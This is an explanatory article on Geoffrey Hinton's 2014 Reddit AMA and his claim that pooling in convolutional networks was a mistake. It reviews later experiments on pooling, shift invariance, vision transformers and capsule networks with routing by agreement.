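# Geoffrey Hinton's 2014 AMA on r/MachineLearning

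## What the AMA was and what Hinton said in it

In November 2014 Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who had worked on neural networks since the early 1970s, answered readers' questions on r/MachineLearning, a discussion forum on the website Reddit. Reddit calls such a session an AMA, short for "ask me anything". The guest posts a short introduction, anyone with an account can post questions below it, and the guest replies to the ones he chooses.

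A neural network is a program built from many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. It learns from examples by changing its weights, without anyone writing rules into it. When the units form many layers, the method is called deep learning. For much of Hinton's career, most of his colleagues thought it was a dead end. By 2014, the largest technology companies were bidding for people who could do it. Hinton used part of the AMA to attack one of deep learning's standard components.

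Most of what follows about Hinton's answers comes from two articles that KDnuggets, a news site for data scientists, published in December 2014. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, wrote *Geoff Hinton AMA*. *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* collects quotations under topic headings. Both articles are selective, so the AMA may have covered subjects that neither mentions.

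### Hinton in 2014

Hinton came to computing through an interest in the brain. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in an interview for *Machine Learning*, a podcast series on the field's history, that this interest began in 1966, when a school friend suggested that the brain might spread each memory over many places, as a hologram does. He took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge and then a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, where his supervisor spent five years trying to talk him out of neural networks. In his introduction to the AMA, he wrote that he was still looking for a procedure that could find complex structure in large datasets, and that he wanted "to show that this is how the brain learns to see".

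A 2012 competition changed his standing. Entrants had to write programs that named the object in each photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. Hinton told Mitchell that the best existing systems had levelled off at about 25% errors. A network by his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, with some of his own ideas added, got 15 or 16%. Some of his most vigorous opponents in computer vision conceded after seeing the result, which in his experience "never happens in science".

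Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever incorporated a company, DNNresearch, in 2012. In March 2013 the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced its sale and said that Hinton would divide his time between the university and Google. In the Mitchell interview, Hinton said the company existed only so that somebody could buy it and get its staff. By his account, the founders ran an auction from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, with Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bidding, and stopped it at 44 million dollars because by then they cared more about where they would work than about the price.

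At the time of the AMA, Hinton was an emeritus professor at Toronto with a half-time job at Google. His 2015 *Curriculum Vitae* dates his emeritus status to July 2014, while his 2024 *Curriculum Vitae* dates it to January of that year. According to the KDnuggets digest, when a reader asked about his successes at Google, he named the internship of a Toronto student, Navdeep Jaitly. Jaitly had brought a speech-recognition network that two other Toronto students had developed and moved it onto Google's system.

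### The other sessions

Hinton was one of several prominent researchers who answered questions on Reddit in those years. Yann LeCun, of New York University and Facebook, had done so on 15 May 2014. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* contains a selection of his replies, which mention Hinton twice. LeCun said that his friend Hinton now spent more time at Google than in Toronto. He also warned readers against anybody who claimed to have worked out how the brain works, "except if it's Geoff Hinton making the claim". This was an old joke in the field, and the KDnuggets digest has another version, in which Hinton has discovered how the brain really works once a year for 25 years.

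Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories in Switzerland and Munich had developed a widely used kind of network for speech and text, began his AMA on 4 March 2015 and was still answering questions days later. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* records that one reader asked why Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal were always seen together, but never with Schmidhuber. He attributed this partly to the 6,000 kilometres between their laboratories. Bengio also held an AMA. Andrew Ng and Adam Coates of the Chinese company Baidu held theirs on 14 April 2015, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Key Takeaways from Andrew Ng and Adam Coates AMA on Reddit* (2015).

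In the AMA, specialists were talking mostly to other specialists and students, so Hinton could be blunt and leave his terms unexplained. Four of those terms need explaining here.

### Convolution, pooling and backpropagation

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers. A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters at every position of that grid. Suppose a filter has three rows of three weights. At each position the network multiplies the nine pixel values under the filter by the nine weights and adds up the products, and the total measures how well that patch of the image matches the filter's pattern, perhaps an edge at a particular slant. With *x* for the image and *w* for the filter, the score at position (*i*, *j*) is

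s(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b),

where the sum runs over the rows *a* and columns *b* of the filter. A simple further function, for example one that turns negative scores into zero, then acts on each score. The resulting grid is a feature map. Later layers treat feature maps as if they were images and find patterns among the patterns, and the last layers combine these into a verdict such as "cat". The filters themselves come out of training; no programmer draws them.

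*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) credits the design to work published in 1980 and 1989. Hinton and four others wrote one of the 1989 papers, on recognizing speech sounds, so in 2014 he was criticizing a family of networks he had helped create.

Pooling usually comes after one or more of these filtering layers. It replaces a small patch of filter outputs with one number, such as the largest (max-pooling) or the average. If four neighbouring outputs are 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, max-pooling passes on 0.8 and average-pooling passes on 0.25. With non-overlapping two-by-two patches, the next layer receives a map a quarter of the size. Lipton describes max-pooling with non-overlapping patches, but patches can also overlap. Hinton and four colleagues used overlapping patches in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) and found that the overlap helped.

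Now let the 0.8 move to any of the other three cells in its patch. The maximum is still 0.8. This is invariance: the output stays the same when the input is moved or turned. Equivariance means that the output changes in step with the input, so that position and orientation can still be read from it. Filtering on its own is equivariant to shifts, leaving aside the edges of the picture: slide the photograph three pixels to the right and the feature map slides three pixels to the right. If *T* stands for the shift and *f* for the operation, then

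- f(Tx) = f(x) for an invariant operation;
- f(Tx) = T f(x) for an equivariant one.

Pooling is somewhere between the two. It keeps the coarse position of a feature, since the pooled map still shows which patch the 0.8 came from, but discards the exact location within the patch. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) describes features as becoming "increasingly invariant to local transformations of the input image" over several rounds of filtering and pooling. The invariance is never complete, because a shift that moves the 0.8 into the next patch still changes the pooled map.

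Backpropagation is how such a network learns. It is the algorithm that works out how each connection contributed to the error, so that each can be adjusted. The network first produces an answer, and the program measures how wrong the answer is. It then goes back through the layers from last to first, using the chain rule of calculus to find out how much the error *E* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

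w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times, on a few randomly chosen examples at a time, and this repetition is what "stochastic gradient descent" means.

Hinton told Mitchell that several groups invented backpropagation, and he does not claim to have invented it himself. He said that he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that it could learn useful descriptions of things by itself. His demonstration used 112 facts from family trees, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. He trained a network on 104 of them to predict the second person from the other two items, and kept eight for testing. The network represented each person by six numbers. When Hinton examined these numbers, he found that they represented features such as nationality, generation and branch of the family, which he had not given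 the network.

### His main claims

As the two KDnuggets articles report them, Hinton's principal claims in the AMA were these:

- Pooling is "a big mistake" in the design of convolutional networks, and its very success in practice is "a disaster".
- Networks should replace their unstructured layers with capsules, which are groups of neurons whose joint output indicates whether a thing is present and what its position, orientation and other properties are.
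- The success of deep learning makes it more believable that the brain learns many layers of representation by stochastic gradient descent, though how it does so is probably a long way from being understood.
- Over the next five years the most exciting work would be on understanding video and text, and he would be disappointed if by the end of them no program could watch a YouTube video and tell the story of what happened.
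- In the long run, machine learning will probably turn into something that struck most specialists in 2014 as "utterly ridiculous" and that they would have turned down as a conference paper.

Hinton's claims differ in how easily they can be tested. Anyone could test his judgement of pooling, and his five-year forecast has a date. His long-term remark is nearly impossible to refute. Capsules were then a research programme. Hinton called them the main thing he was working on, and he was recommending them before he had results to match those of the networks he wanted to replace.

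### The question about hype

One reader asked Hinton about an interview that had annoyed many people in the field a few weeks earlier. Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor and one of the most respected figures in machine learning, had given it to Lee Gomes on 3 October (*Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, 2014). Jordan described deep learning as largely a rebranding of neural networks from the 1980s and earlier. He granted that it was good at certain kinds of image classification but thought the talk of a revolution in computer vision "overwrought". He called the idea that deep learning rested on an understanding of how the brain processes information "patently false". Jordan, who had held a Reddit AMA himself, objected to the interview's headline and to how the magazine had characterized his views (*Michael Jordan on Big Data*, 2014).

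Hinton replied that he shared Jordan's feeling about the recent hype but disagreed with him on other points. Lipton paraphrases the reply, so it is hard to know how strongly Hinton agreed, but the agreement cannot have gone very far. Jordan had just told Gomes that it was still hard for a machine to talk about many different objects in one scene and how they relate to each other. Hinton expected the field to do that with video within five years. He also defended the link with biology, saying that much of the motivation for deep networks "did come from looking at the brain". His complaint about hype seems to have been about the excitement over existing methods. He was, if anything, more optimistic than Jordan about what neural networks would eventually do, and less satisfied with the ones that had made him famous.

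### What the reports left out

Lipton centered his KDnuggets article on this disagreement over the brain. He opens with a well-known textbook's remark that people learned to fly once they stopped imitating birds, then contrasts Jordan's views with Hinton's, and gets to pooling about two-thirds of the way through. He only briefly mentions several other subjects, including the origin of Hinton's work on Boltzmann machines (an early kind of neural network) and the diminishing returns from mining ever more data. He also notes, without elaborating, that Hinton preferred not to choose whether new ideas or more computing power mattered more.

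The KDnuggets digest begins with capsules and includes more about Hinton himself, such as his work at Google, his online course and his fondness for the comedians Fry and Laurie. The sentence about pooling comes near the end, in a list of "other interesting opinions" that also includes the five-year forecast and a proposal that answering questions about pictures would make a better Turing test.

A third source, Analytics Vidhya's *Get Knowledge from Best Ever Data Science Discussions on Reddit* (2016), quotes three of Hinton's answers, two of which are in neither KDnuggets article. In one he reasons that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds. That leaves some 100,000 connections to set per second of life, far more than any teacher could correct, so most learning must come from raw perception. In the other he explains "dark knowledge", his term for the information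 hidden in the very small probabilities that a network gives to wrong answers. The KDnuggets digest has a shortened version of the remaining answer, in which Hinton says that he was convinced from an early age that much of what his teachers and the other children believed was nonsense, and that this was good training for a scientist. Analytics Vidhya's longer version begins with his father, a Stalinist who sent him to a Christian school, and ends with the "nasty shock" of finding out what Stalin had done.

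Both KDnuggets articles quote Hinton's verdict on pooling, but neither quotes his reasons for it. Lipton explains in his own words that pooling loses spatial information that could be valuable.

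## Was pooling a mistake?

KDnuggets quotes Hinton as calling pooling "a big mistake" in the AMA and adding that "the fact that it works so well is a disaster". Lipton mentions there that pooling loses spatial information, and the argument behind this point is good and easy to reconstruct.

Two eyes, a nose and a mouth make a face only if the mouth is below the nose and the eyes are side by side above it. A program needs the relative positions of these parts to tell a face from a jumble of the same parts, and it needs quite precise positions to tell one face from another. Pooling throws away some of that precision every few layers, before the later layers can use it.

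Take a row of four filter outputs and pool it in pairs, keeping the larger number of each pair:

- [9, 0, 0, 0] gives [9, 0];
- [0, 9, 0, 0] gives [9, 0];
- [0, 0, 9, 0] gives [0, 9].

Suppose the 9 is the response of an eye detector. When the eye moves one pixel to the right, the pooled row stays the same, so later layers receive no information about the move. When it moves one more pixel, both pooled numbers change completely. Now add a nose detector. Both rows pool to [9, 0] whether the eye is in the first cell and the nose in the second or the other way round, so the network loses the order of the two parts. VGG, a standard image network of 2014, pools five times, halving the map's width and height each time, so one step in its last map corresponds to 32 pixels of the photograph.

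On this view, "disaster" presumably refers to incentives. As long as pooling gave good test scores, few people had a reason to look for something better.

### The case for pooling

Hinton had endorsed pooling two years earlier in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. He and four colleagues wrote that pooling gives a network some local translation invariance, "which improves generalization", meaning accuracy on images outside the training set. They compared pooling units to complex cells in the visual cortex of mammals, which combine the signals of several simpler cells and are less sensitive to exact position. Both of the paper's object-recognition networks had three pooling layers, and the larger one set a record on ImageNet with an error rate of 42.4%.

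There are also practical arguments for pooling. Two-by-two pooling cuts the multiplications in the next layer to a quarter. It also lets later filters cover a larger area, so a three-by-three filter after the pooling layer covers a six-by-six area of the map before it. Finally, it makes the network less sensitive to small shifts that don't change what an object is, such as a cat's ear being one pixel further to the left.

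In reply to the argument about arrangement, defenders also say that a network can detect an arrangement before it pools. Early layers find fine arrangements, such as two edges meeting in a corner, at full resolution. Pooling then makes the position of the corner uncertain by a pixel or so, which hardly affects a later layer that combines corners into a window. Overlapping the patches preserves more information about position. Hinton and his colleagues used patches three cells wide, spaced two cells apart. A response in cell 2 then reaches only the first patch, while a response in cell 3 reaches the first and the second, so the pattern across patches narrows down the position. They called this "coarse coding".

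Each side thus relies on claims about whether networks need pooling, whether pooling makes them invariant, and whether the information it discards matters. Experiments can test these claims separately.

### Can networks do without it?

The month after the AMA, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) reported in *Striving for Simplicity* what happened when they removed the pooling layers. They thought pooling might help by making the network more invariant, by shrinking the feature maps, or by making training easier because it handles each map separately. They suspected that only the shrinking mattered. If so, an ordinary convolutional layer that moves its filters two pixels at a time (a "stride" of two) should do just as well, because it shrinks the map by the same amount.

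They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. They started from three networks of increasing size, each with two max-pooling layers, and built three variants of each.

| Error on CIFAR-10 test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with max-pooling | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
| Pooling deleted, stride of the previous layer increased | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
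| Pooling replaced by a convolutional layer with stride two | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |
| Pooling kept, extra convolutional layer added | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |

Deleting pooling made every network worse, while replacing it with a learned layer made every network better. But a learned layer adds weights, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows, which have equal numbers of weights. They differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point, and in network A the difference favours pooling. On ImageNet, a single network without max-pooling had an error rate of 41.2%, with about a sixth as many weights as Krizhevsky's 2012 network, which had an error rate of 40.7%. Springenberg and colleagues concluded that pooling was "not strictly necessary", at least for small images, and added that they did not mean to discourage its use.

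This result is mixed for Hinton. Pooling turned out to be dispensable, but if it had been seriously harmful, removing it should have brought a larger gain. The replacement layer is also not a clean test of his reason for objecting to pooling, because it too outputs a quarter as many numbers as it takes in. The main difference is that training decides what to keep. All of these networks also averaged their final maps over the whole image before giving an answer, so none of them kept position to the end.

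In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) measured how distorting an image changes the responses inside networks with and without pooling. They placed a five-by-five grid of points over each ImageNet photograph, moved every point by up to ten pixels in each direction, and stretched the picture smoothly to fit. They then measured how much each layer's response changed, relative to the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. Before training, networks with max-pooling were more stable, as researchers had generally assumed. During training they became more sensitive to distortion, and by the end networks with and without pooling had nearly the same pattern of stability from layer to layer. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with five different ways of shrinking the feature maps.

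The trained networks' stability came largely from the smoothness of their filters. A filter whose neighbouring weights are similar works like a slight blur followed by a coarser filter, so a network can learn its own version of pooling. When Ruderman and colleagues created tasks with stronger distortions, the networks learned smoother filters. They concluded that pooling starts a network off with too much stability, which training then has to undo. That is about as close as these experiments come to Hinton's complaint. Training did undo the excess stability, which explains why the problem Hinton complained about had so little effect on test scores.

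### Does it make networks invariant?

The third row of the worked example suggests that pooling is an unreliable source of invariance. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, moving or resizing each picture by a single pixel, which no person would notice. One version of ResNet50, a widely used network, changed its top answer 14% of the time when they cropped the photographs as in training, and 29% when they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background. For another version the figures were 6% and 20%.

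The cause is subsampling, the practice of keeping only every second (or third, or fourth) position. Write *r*(*x*) for the response of a filter at position *x*, and shift the image by δ. Without subsampling, the responses shift too, and their sum over the whole image (ignoring the edges) stays the same:

Σ r(x − δ) = Σ r(x).

A network that adds up its responses at the end and never subsamples is therefore exactly invariant to shifts. Azulay and Weiss confirmed this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. It was about as accurate as the same network with subsampling, but this approach takes too much computation for large images. With subsampling, exact invariance is guaranteed only when the shift is a multiple of all the steps combined. In one of their networks the combined step was 60 pixels in each direction, so invariance was guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600. Strided convolutions have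 the same problem, so replacing pooling with them, as Springenberg and colleagues did, does not solve it.

Training on shifted pictures did not fix the problem either. The networks learned to tolerate shifts in pictures that resembled the training set, where photographers tend to put the dog's face in the middle. The chance that a shift would change the answer was close to zero for typical pictures but approached 30% for unusual ones.

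Signal engineers have long known to blur a signal before subsampling it. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) pointed out that max-pooling consists of two operations, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result. He put a small blur between them. In the example above, with the ends of the row joined and blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the three pooled rows become [6.75, 2.25], [6.75, 2.25] and [2.25, 6.75]. The jump at the second shift is half as large as before.

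On ImageNet, the blur raised ResNet50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. It also raised consistency, which is how often the network gives the same answer for two shifted copies of a picture, by up to 2.1 points. For comparison, doubling the number of layers added 1.2 points of accuracy and 0.6 of consistency. Zhang had not expected the gain in accuracy, since blurring removes information. But a blurred map records more accurately how far a feature has moved, which makes his result mildly favourable to Hinton.

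Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks in a later version of their paper and found that the blur only partly fixed the problem. Shifting a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed the answer about 15% of the time. The blur works perfectly only if everything after it is linear, and neural networks are not. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a single spike and its shifted copy, which become (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0) after blurring and subsampling. Both add up to 8, but if the next step discards values of 5 or less, only the 6 in the second remains.

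Later methods got rid of the fixed sampling grid. With a step of two there are four possible grids in an image, depending on where one starts. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), Chaman and Dokmanic let the network choose the grid on which the responses are strongest, so that the grid moves along with the picture. Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, go a step further. Their layer finds the highest value in the map, describes the map with a set of smooth wave-like functions centred on that point, and rebuilds a smaller map from the description. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, here with the network ResNet-18:

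| Method | Same answer after a shift | Accuracy | Time relative to max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 90.9% | 92.0% | 1 |
| Zhang's blur | 98.1% | 94.3% | 1.5 |
| Chaman and Dokmanic's moving grid | 100% | 94.5% | 9.5 |
| Singh and colleagues' centred functions | 100% | 95.5% | 10 |

The guarantee covers only shifts in which whatever leaves one side of the picture comes back on the other, which doesn't happen when a camera moves. The pictures are also tiny, and Singh and colleagues name the computation needed for large maps as their main limitation. Still, they have shown that a network can shrink its maps, be exactly invariant to this kind of shift and gain accuracy. Max-pooling had seemed a reasonable compromise partly because nobody knew how to do all three at once.

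A second 2026 experiment used more pooling as the remedy. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues modified VGG-16, whose last layers have separate weights for every position in the final feature map. They added global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. They trained on 60,000 ImageNet photographs in 160 classes and tested on 10,000 more, shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. The original network lost 0.09 of its accuracy on average when the picture moved off centre. A version that averaged the maps at several depths lost 0.05, and one that averaged only the last maps lost 0.06. Average accuracy over all the shifts was 64% for the original, 63.6% with averaging at several depths, and 66.4% with averaging of only the last maps. This last version had 82,000 trainable weights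 instead of 5.2 million.

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues traced the remaining sensitivity to shifts to the local pooling layers they had left in place. In a small test on handwritten digits, accuracy peaked whenever the digit had moved by a multiple of the patch size.

### Does the lost position matter?

Pooling apparently does little harm when the task is to name the main object in a photograph. Averaging entire feature maps discards all the position information left in them, yet VGG-16 got slightly better with it. Pooling's defenders explain this well by pointing out that, by the last layer, each number already represents a large piece of the image, including how its parts are arranged. That would suggest discarding position late. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* draws a similar lesson from research on rotation, where "premature invariance frequently degrades performance". It illustrates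 too much invariance with the digit 6, which a network should still recognize after a slight turn, but which becomes a 9 after half a turn.

"Spatial information" can mean a pattern's position in the frame or its internal layout. The layer in Singh and colleagues' centred method discards the position but keeps the layout around the pattern's highest point. Max-pooling does roughly the reverse, keeping the approximate position and losing the exact layout within each patch. Hinton's argument is about layout, so results on shifting whole pictures test it only indirectly.

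The loss is plainer in other tasks. In *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation*, Kaya, Bilik and Stainvas (2025) had networks estimate how far one image was rotated and shifted relative to another. Ordinary max-pooling tends to lose the locations needed for this, so they used a version that passes on each maximum's location along with its value. With that version, [9, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 9, 0, 0] from the worked example would give different results. Zhang found a similar problem in a network that draws building façades from a plan. As he slid the plan sideways, a window changed from two bars to one and back.

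Hinton's reason seems right for tasks that depend on exact geometry, but weak for ImageNet classification, the field's main benchmark in 2014. Models were scored there on whether they labeled a dog correctly, regardless of whether they could tell which way it was facing.

### Vision transformers

From 2020, the vision transformer competed with convolutional networks. One of its inventors, Alexey Dosovitskiy, had also worked on *Striving for Simplicity*. The transformer was originally a network for text, in which every word can draw on every other word. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as they could.

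The vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, so that an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of them. It writes out the pixel values of each patch as a list *x* and multiplies the list by a learned matrix *E*. It then adds a learned "position embedding", a further list of numbers that is different for each place in the image. With one extra item, *x*(class), which will collect the answer, the input to the first layer is

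z = [x(class); x₁E; x₂E; … ; x_N E] + E(pos).

In each layer, a process called attention gives every patch a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, with weights computed from the patches' contents. No layer replaces a neighbourhood with its maximum, and all 196 patches keep their own entries through to the last layer. The first step need not lose information either, since a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels consists of 768 numbers and the smallest of the three models turns it into another 768.

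This is much closer to what Hinton wanted than max-pooling is, but the success of transformers doesn't show that he was right about pooling, because transformers also differ from convolutional networks in their attention, their lack of built-in assumptions about images and their need for more data. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures alone, they scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. They pulled ahead with 14 to 300 million pictures, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues summed up as "large scale training trumps inductive bias". A transformer that they trained on 303 million pictures got 87.76% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network from earlier work that was trained on the same pictures. The transformer needed about a fifteenth of the computation, although they caution that training schedules and other settings also affect that figure.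 Such a saving in computation is reason enough for a field to switch to transformers, regardless of how they handle position.

The losing side had also mostly given up local max-pooling by then. ResNets, the rival's family, normally have a single max-pooling layer and use strided convolutions for the rest of their downsampling. Transformers also divide the image into a coarse grid, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

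Kaya and colleagues' comparison is another reason for caution, because their task depends on position. Transformers did better than convolutional networks when there was plenty of training data, but the two were about equal when there was very little. If transformers did better mainly because they keep position, one would expect them to do better with little data too.

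## Capsules, the alternative Hinton proposed

Hinton wanted capsules to replace pooling. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents both whether a thing is present and its pose, meaning its position, orientation and size relative to the viewer. According to KDnuggets's digest of the AMA, he thought capsules were much more like cortical columns, the narrow stacks of nerve cells that run through the depth of the cortex, than the usual unstructured layers were. insideHPC's *What is Wrong with Convolutional Neural Nets?* (2017) quotes a later talk in which he specified that standard networks, which have neurons, layers and whole networks, need another level between the neuron and the layer.

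He also thought capsules might be harder to fool. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had recently shown that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. Presumably Hinton reasoned that an attacker would have to alter many parts in a coordinated way, so that they still fitted together, but as the wrong object.

### An older idea

By then Hinton had been arguing for capsules for at least three years. In *Transforming Auto-encoders*, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) called convolutional networks "misguided in what they are trying to achieve", a year before Krizhevsky's own convolutional network won the ImageNet competition. In his lecture slides *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously*, Hinton (2013) called them "doomed" because pooling loses precise position and because they cannot apply what they have learned about a shape to a radically new viewpoint.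 For example, a network trained only on upright chairs needs new examples to learn upside-down ones.

The lecture's title refers to computer graphics. A graphics program stores a face as a set of parts, with a matrix for each part that fixes its place within the face. To draw the face from a new angle, the program changes the pose of the whole and works out the poses of the parts by multiplying matrices. Hinton wanted vision to do this in reverse. If the matrix T(A) describes the pose of a mouth and T(AC) the mouth's fixed relation to a face, their product predicts the pose of the face. A nose, B, gives a second prediction, and a face is present if the two match:

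T(A) · T(AC) ≈ T(B) · T(BC).

The network should store the fixed relations in its weights, since they are the same from every viewpoint, and use the activity of its neurons to represent the poses, which change with the viewpoint.

He had some psychological evidence that people also see objects through built-in frames of reference. In the lecture he asked students to imagine a wire cube balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and to point to the remaining corners. Most people point to four corners in a square about halfway up, but there are actually six.

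The 2011 paper dealt with the first step, getting from pixels to poses. Its simplest network had 30 capsules, each of which took in an image of a handwritten digit and produced a probability *p* that its feature was present and a position *x*, *y*. The network also received the size of a shift, Δx and Δy, and was trained to output the shifted digit. It added the shift to every capsule's *x* and *y*, and each capsule then generated its own contribution to the image, which the network multiplied by *p*. The capsules' features were not specified in advance, but the network could produce the correct image only if *x* and *y* followed the position of something in the picture, and after training they did. A larger version with 900 capsules generated images of cars from new viewpoints, including car models that were not in its training set.

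These networks still needed each image's movement as an input, and the paper left assembling parts into wholes for later work.

### Routing by agreement

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, supplied the missing step. An eye could belong to a face or to a fish, so the network needs a procedure for deciding which capsule for a whole should receive the output of the eye capsule. This is routing. In Sabour and colleagues' version, the output of a capsule is a list of numbers, or vector. Its direction represents the pose and other properties, and its length represents the probability that the thing is there. For each image, the network goes through these steps:

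1. It multiplies the output u(i) of each part by a learned matrix to predict the output of each possible whole: û(j|i) = W(ij) u(i).
2. It gives each part a set of weights, one for each whole, which add up to 1: c(ij) = exp b(ij) / Σₖ exp b(ik). Every *b* starts at zero, so the weights start out equal.
3. It adds up the weighted predictions for each whole: s(j) = Σᵢ c(ij) û(j|i).
4. It squashes the total so that its length stays below 1: v(j) = [ |s(j)|² / (1 + |s(j)|²) ] · s(j) / |s(j)|.
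5. It compares each prediction with the result and raises *b* where they agree: b(ij) ← b(ij) + û(j|i) · v(j). Then it returns to step 2.

Squashing changes a vector's length but not its direction. A length of 0.1 becomes 0.01, a length of 1 becomes 0.5 and a length of 3 becomes 0.9. The product in step 5 is large when two vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. Backpropagation trains the matrices, but the network recalculates the weights *c* for every image.

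Suppose a network whose vectors have only two numbers has found an eye and a mouth. The eye capsule's output is (0, 0.8), and its matrix for "face" has the rows (0, 2.5) and (−2.5, 0). The product, (2, 0), is the eye's prediction for the face. The mouth's prediction for the face is also (2, 0). The two parts are in the wrong arrangement for a fish, so the eye predicts (0, 2), a fish pointing up, while the mouth predicts (0, −2), a fish pointing down.

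| Round | Weight of each part for "face" | Total for "face" | Length of face output | Length of fish output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | (2.00, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | (3.33, 0) | 0.92 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | (3.88, 0) | 0.94 | 0 |

The predictions for the fish cancel out, while those for the face reinforce each other and get nearly all the weight. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, all four predictions turn with it. The face's output then points in a new direction, but its length is still 0.94. In *Capsule Networks*, the abstract of a talk he gave in February 2019, Hinton says that recognition carries over to new viewpoints because all the poses change in the same way, so the coincidence remains. He describes max-pooling as a primitive form of routing, because it also chooses which signals to pass upwards, but picks the strongest without checking whether they fit together.

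### What the 2017 network could do

The network was small. Two convolutional layers turned a picture of a handwritten digit into 1,152 capsules of eight numbers each, and routing connected these to ten capsules of 16 numbers, one for each digit. Training pushed the length of the right digit's capsule above 0.9 and the others below 0.1. A second network was trained to redraw the picture from the winning capsule's 16 numbers, which forced the capsule to encode how the digit looked. When Sabour and colleagues changed one of these numbers, the redrawn digit changed in width, slant or stroke thickness.

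| Test | Capsule network, errors | Convolutional network, errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (single handwritten digits) | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Two digits, one on top of the other | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| affNIST (slightly rotated, stretched or slanted digits) | 21% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 10.6% | not tested |

On MNIST's 10,000 test pictures, the difference was 14 digits, but the capsule network had only 8.2 million weights against 35.4 million. The result on overlapping digits is more impressive, and routing clearly contributed to it, since the error fell from 7.5% with one round to 5.2% with three. For affNIST, both networks trained only on digits that had been shifted, not turned or stretched, so the test measured how well they handled changes absent from their training data.

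The CIFAR-10 result was a warning sign. The 10.6% error came from seven capsule networks combined, while three years earlier Springenberg and colleagues had got about 9% with a single convolutional network that had no pooling layers. Sabour and colleagues attributed the poor result partly to the backgrounds in the photographs. A capsule network is designed to account for everything in an image, and these backgrounds vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model.

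They argued for continuing anyway, because the number of detectors a convolutional network needs grows rapidly as it covers more kinds of variation in pose. The network handles shifts by repeating its detectors across the image. To handle rotation, scale and slant the same way, it would need detectors for every combination. Ten settings for each of six properties make a million combinations, whereas a capsule can describe the pose with six numbers. They compared capsules with recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, which were better in principle than the established method but needed "a lot more small insights" before they could beat it.

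In 2018 the same three researchers published a new version that gave each capsule a matrix for its pose and a separate number for its presence. It replaced the routing procedure with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for finding clusters. According to *Shifting Capsule Networks from the Cloud to the Deep Edge* (2021), this version promised fewer parameters and better results on harder datasets such as smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (2019), by Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, introduced a network that learned without labels. It first learned to rebuild an image by arranging small templates, the parts, and then learned a few object capsules that could predict the poses of those parts. The groups it formed matched the true digits 98.7% of the time on MNIST, but only 55% on photographs of house numbers. Both were records for learning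 without labels.

### Where the gains came from

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, tested which components of the 2017 design mattered. They found that the convolutional network it had been compared with was a weak baseline, with filters five pixels wide while the capsule network's were nine. When both used five-pixel filters, the capsule network's lead on affNIST shrank from 13 percentage points to about four.

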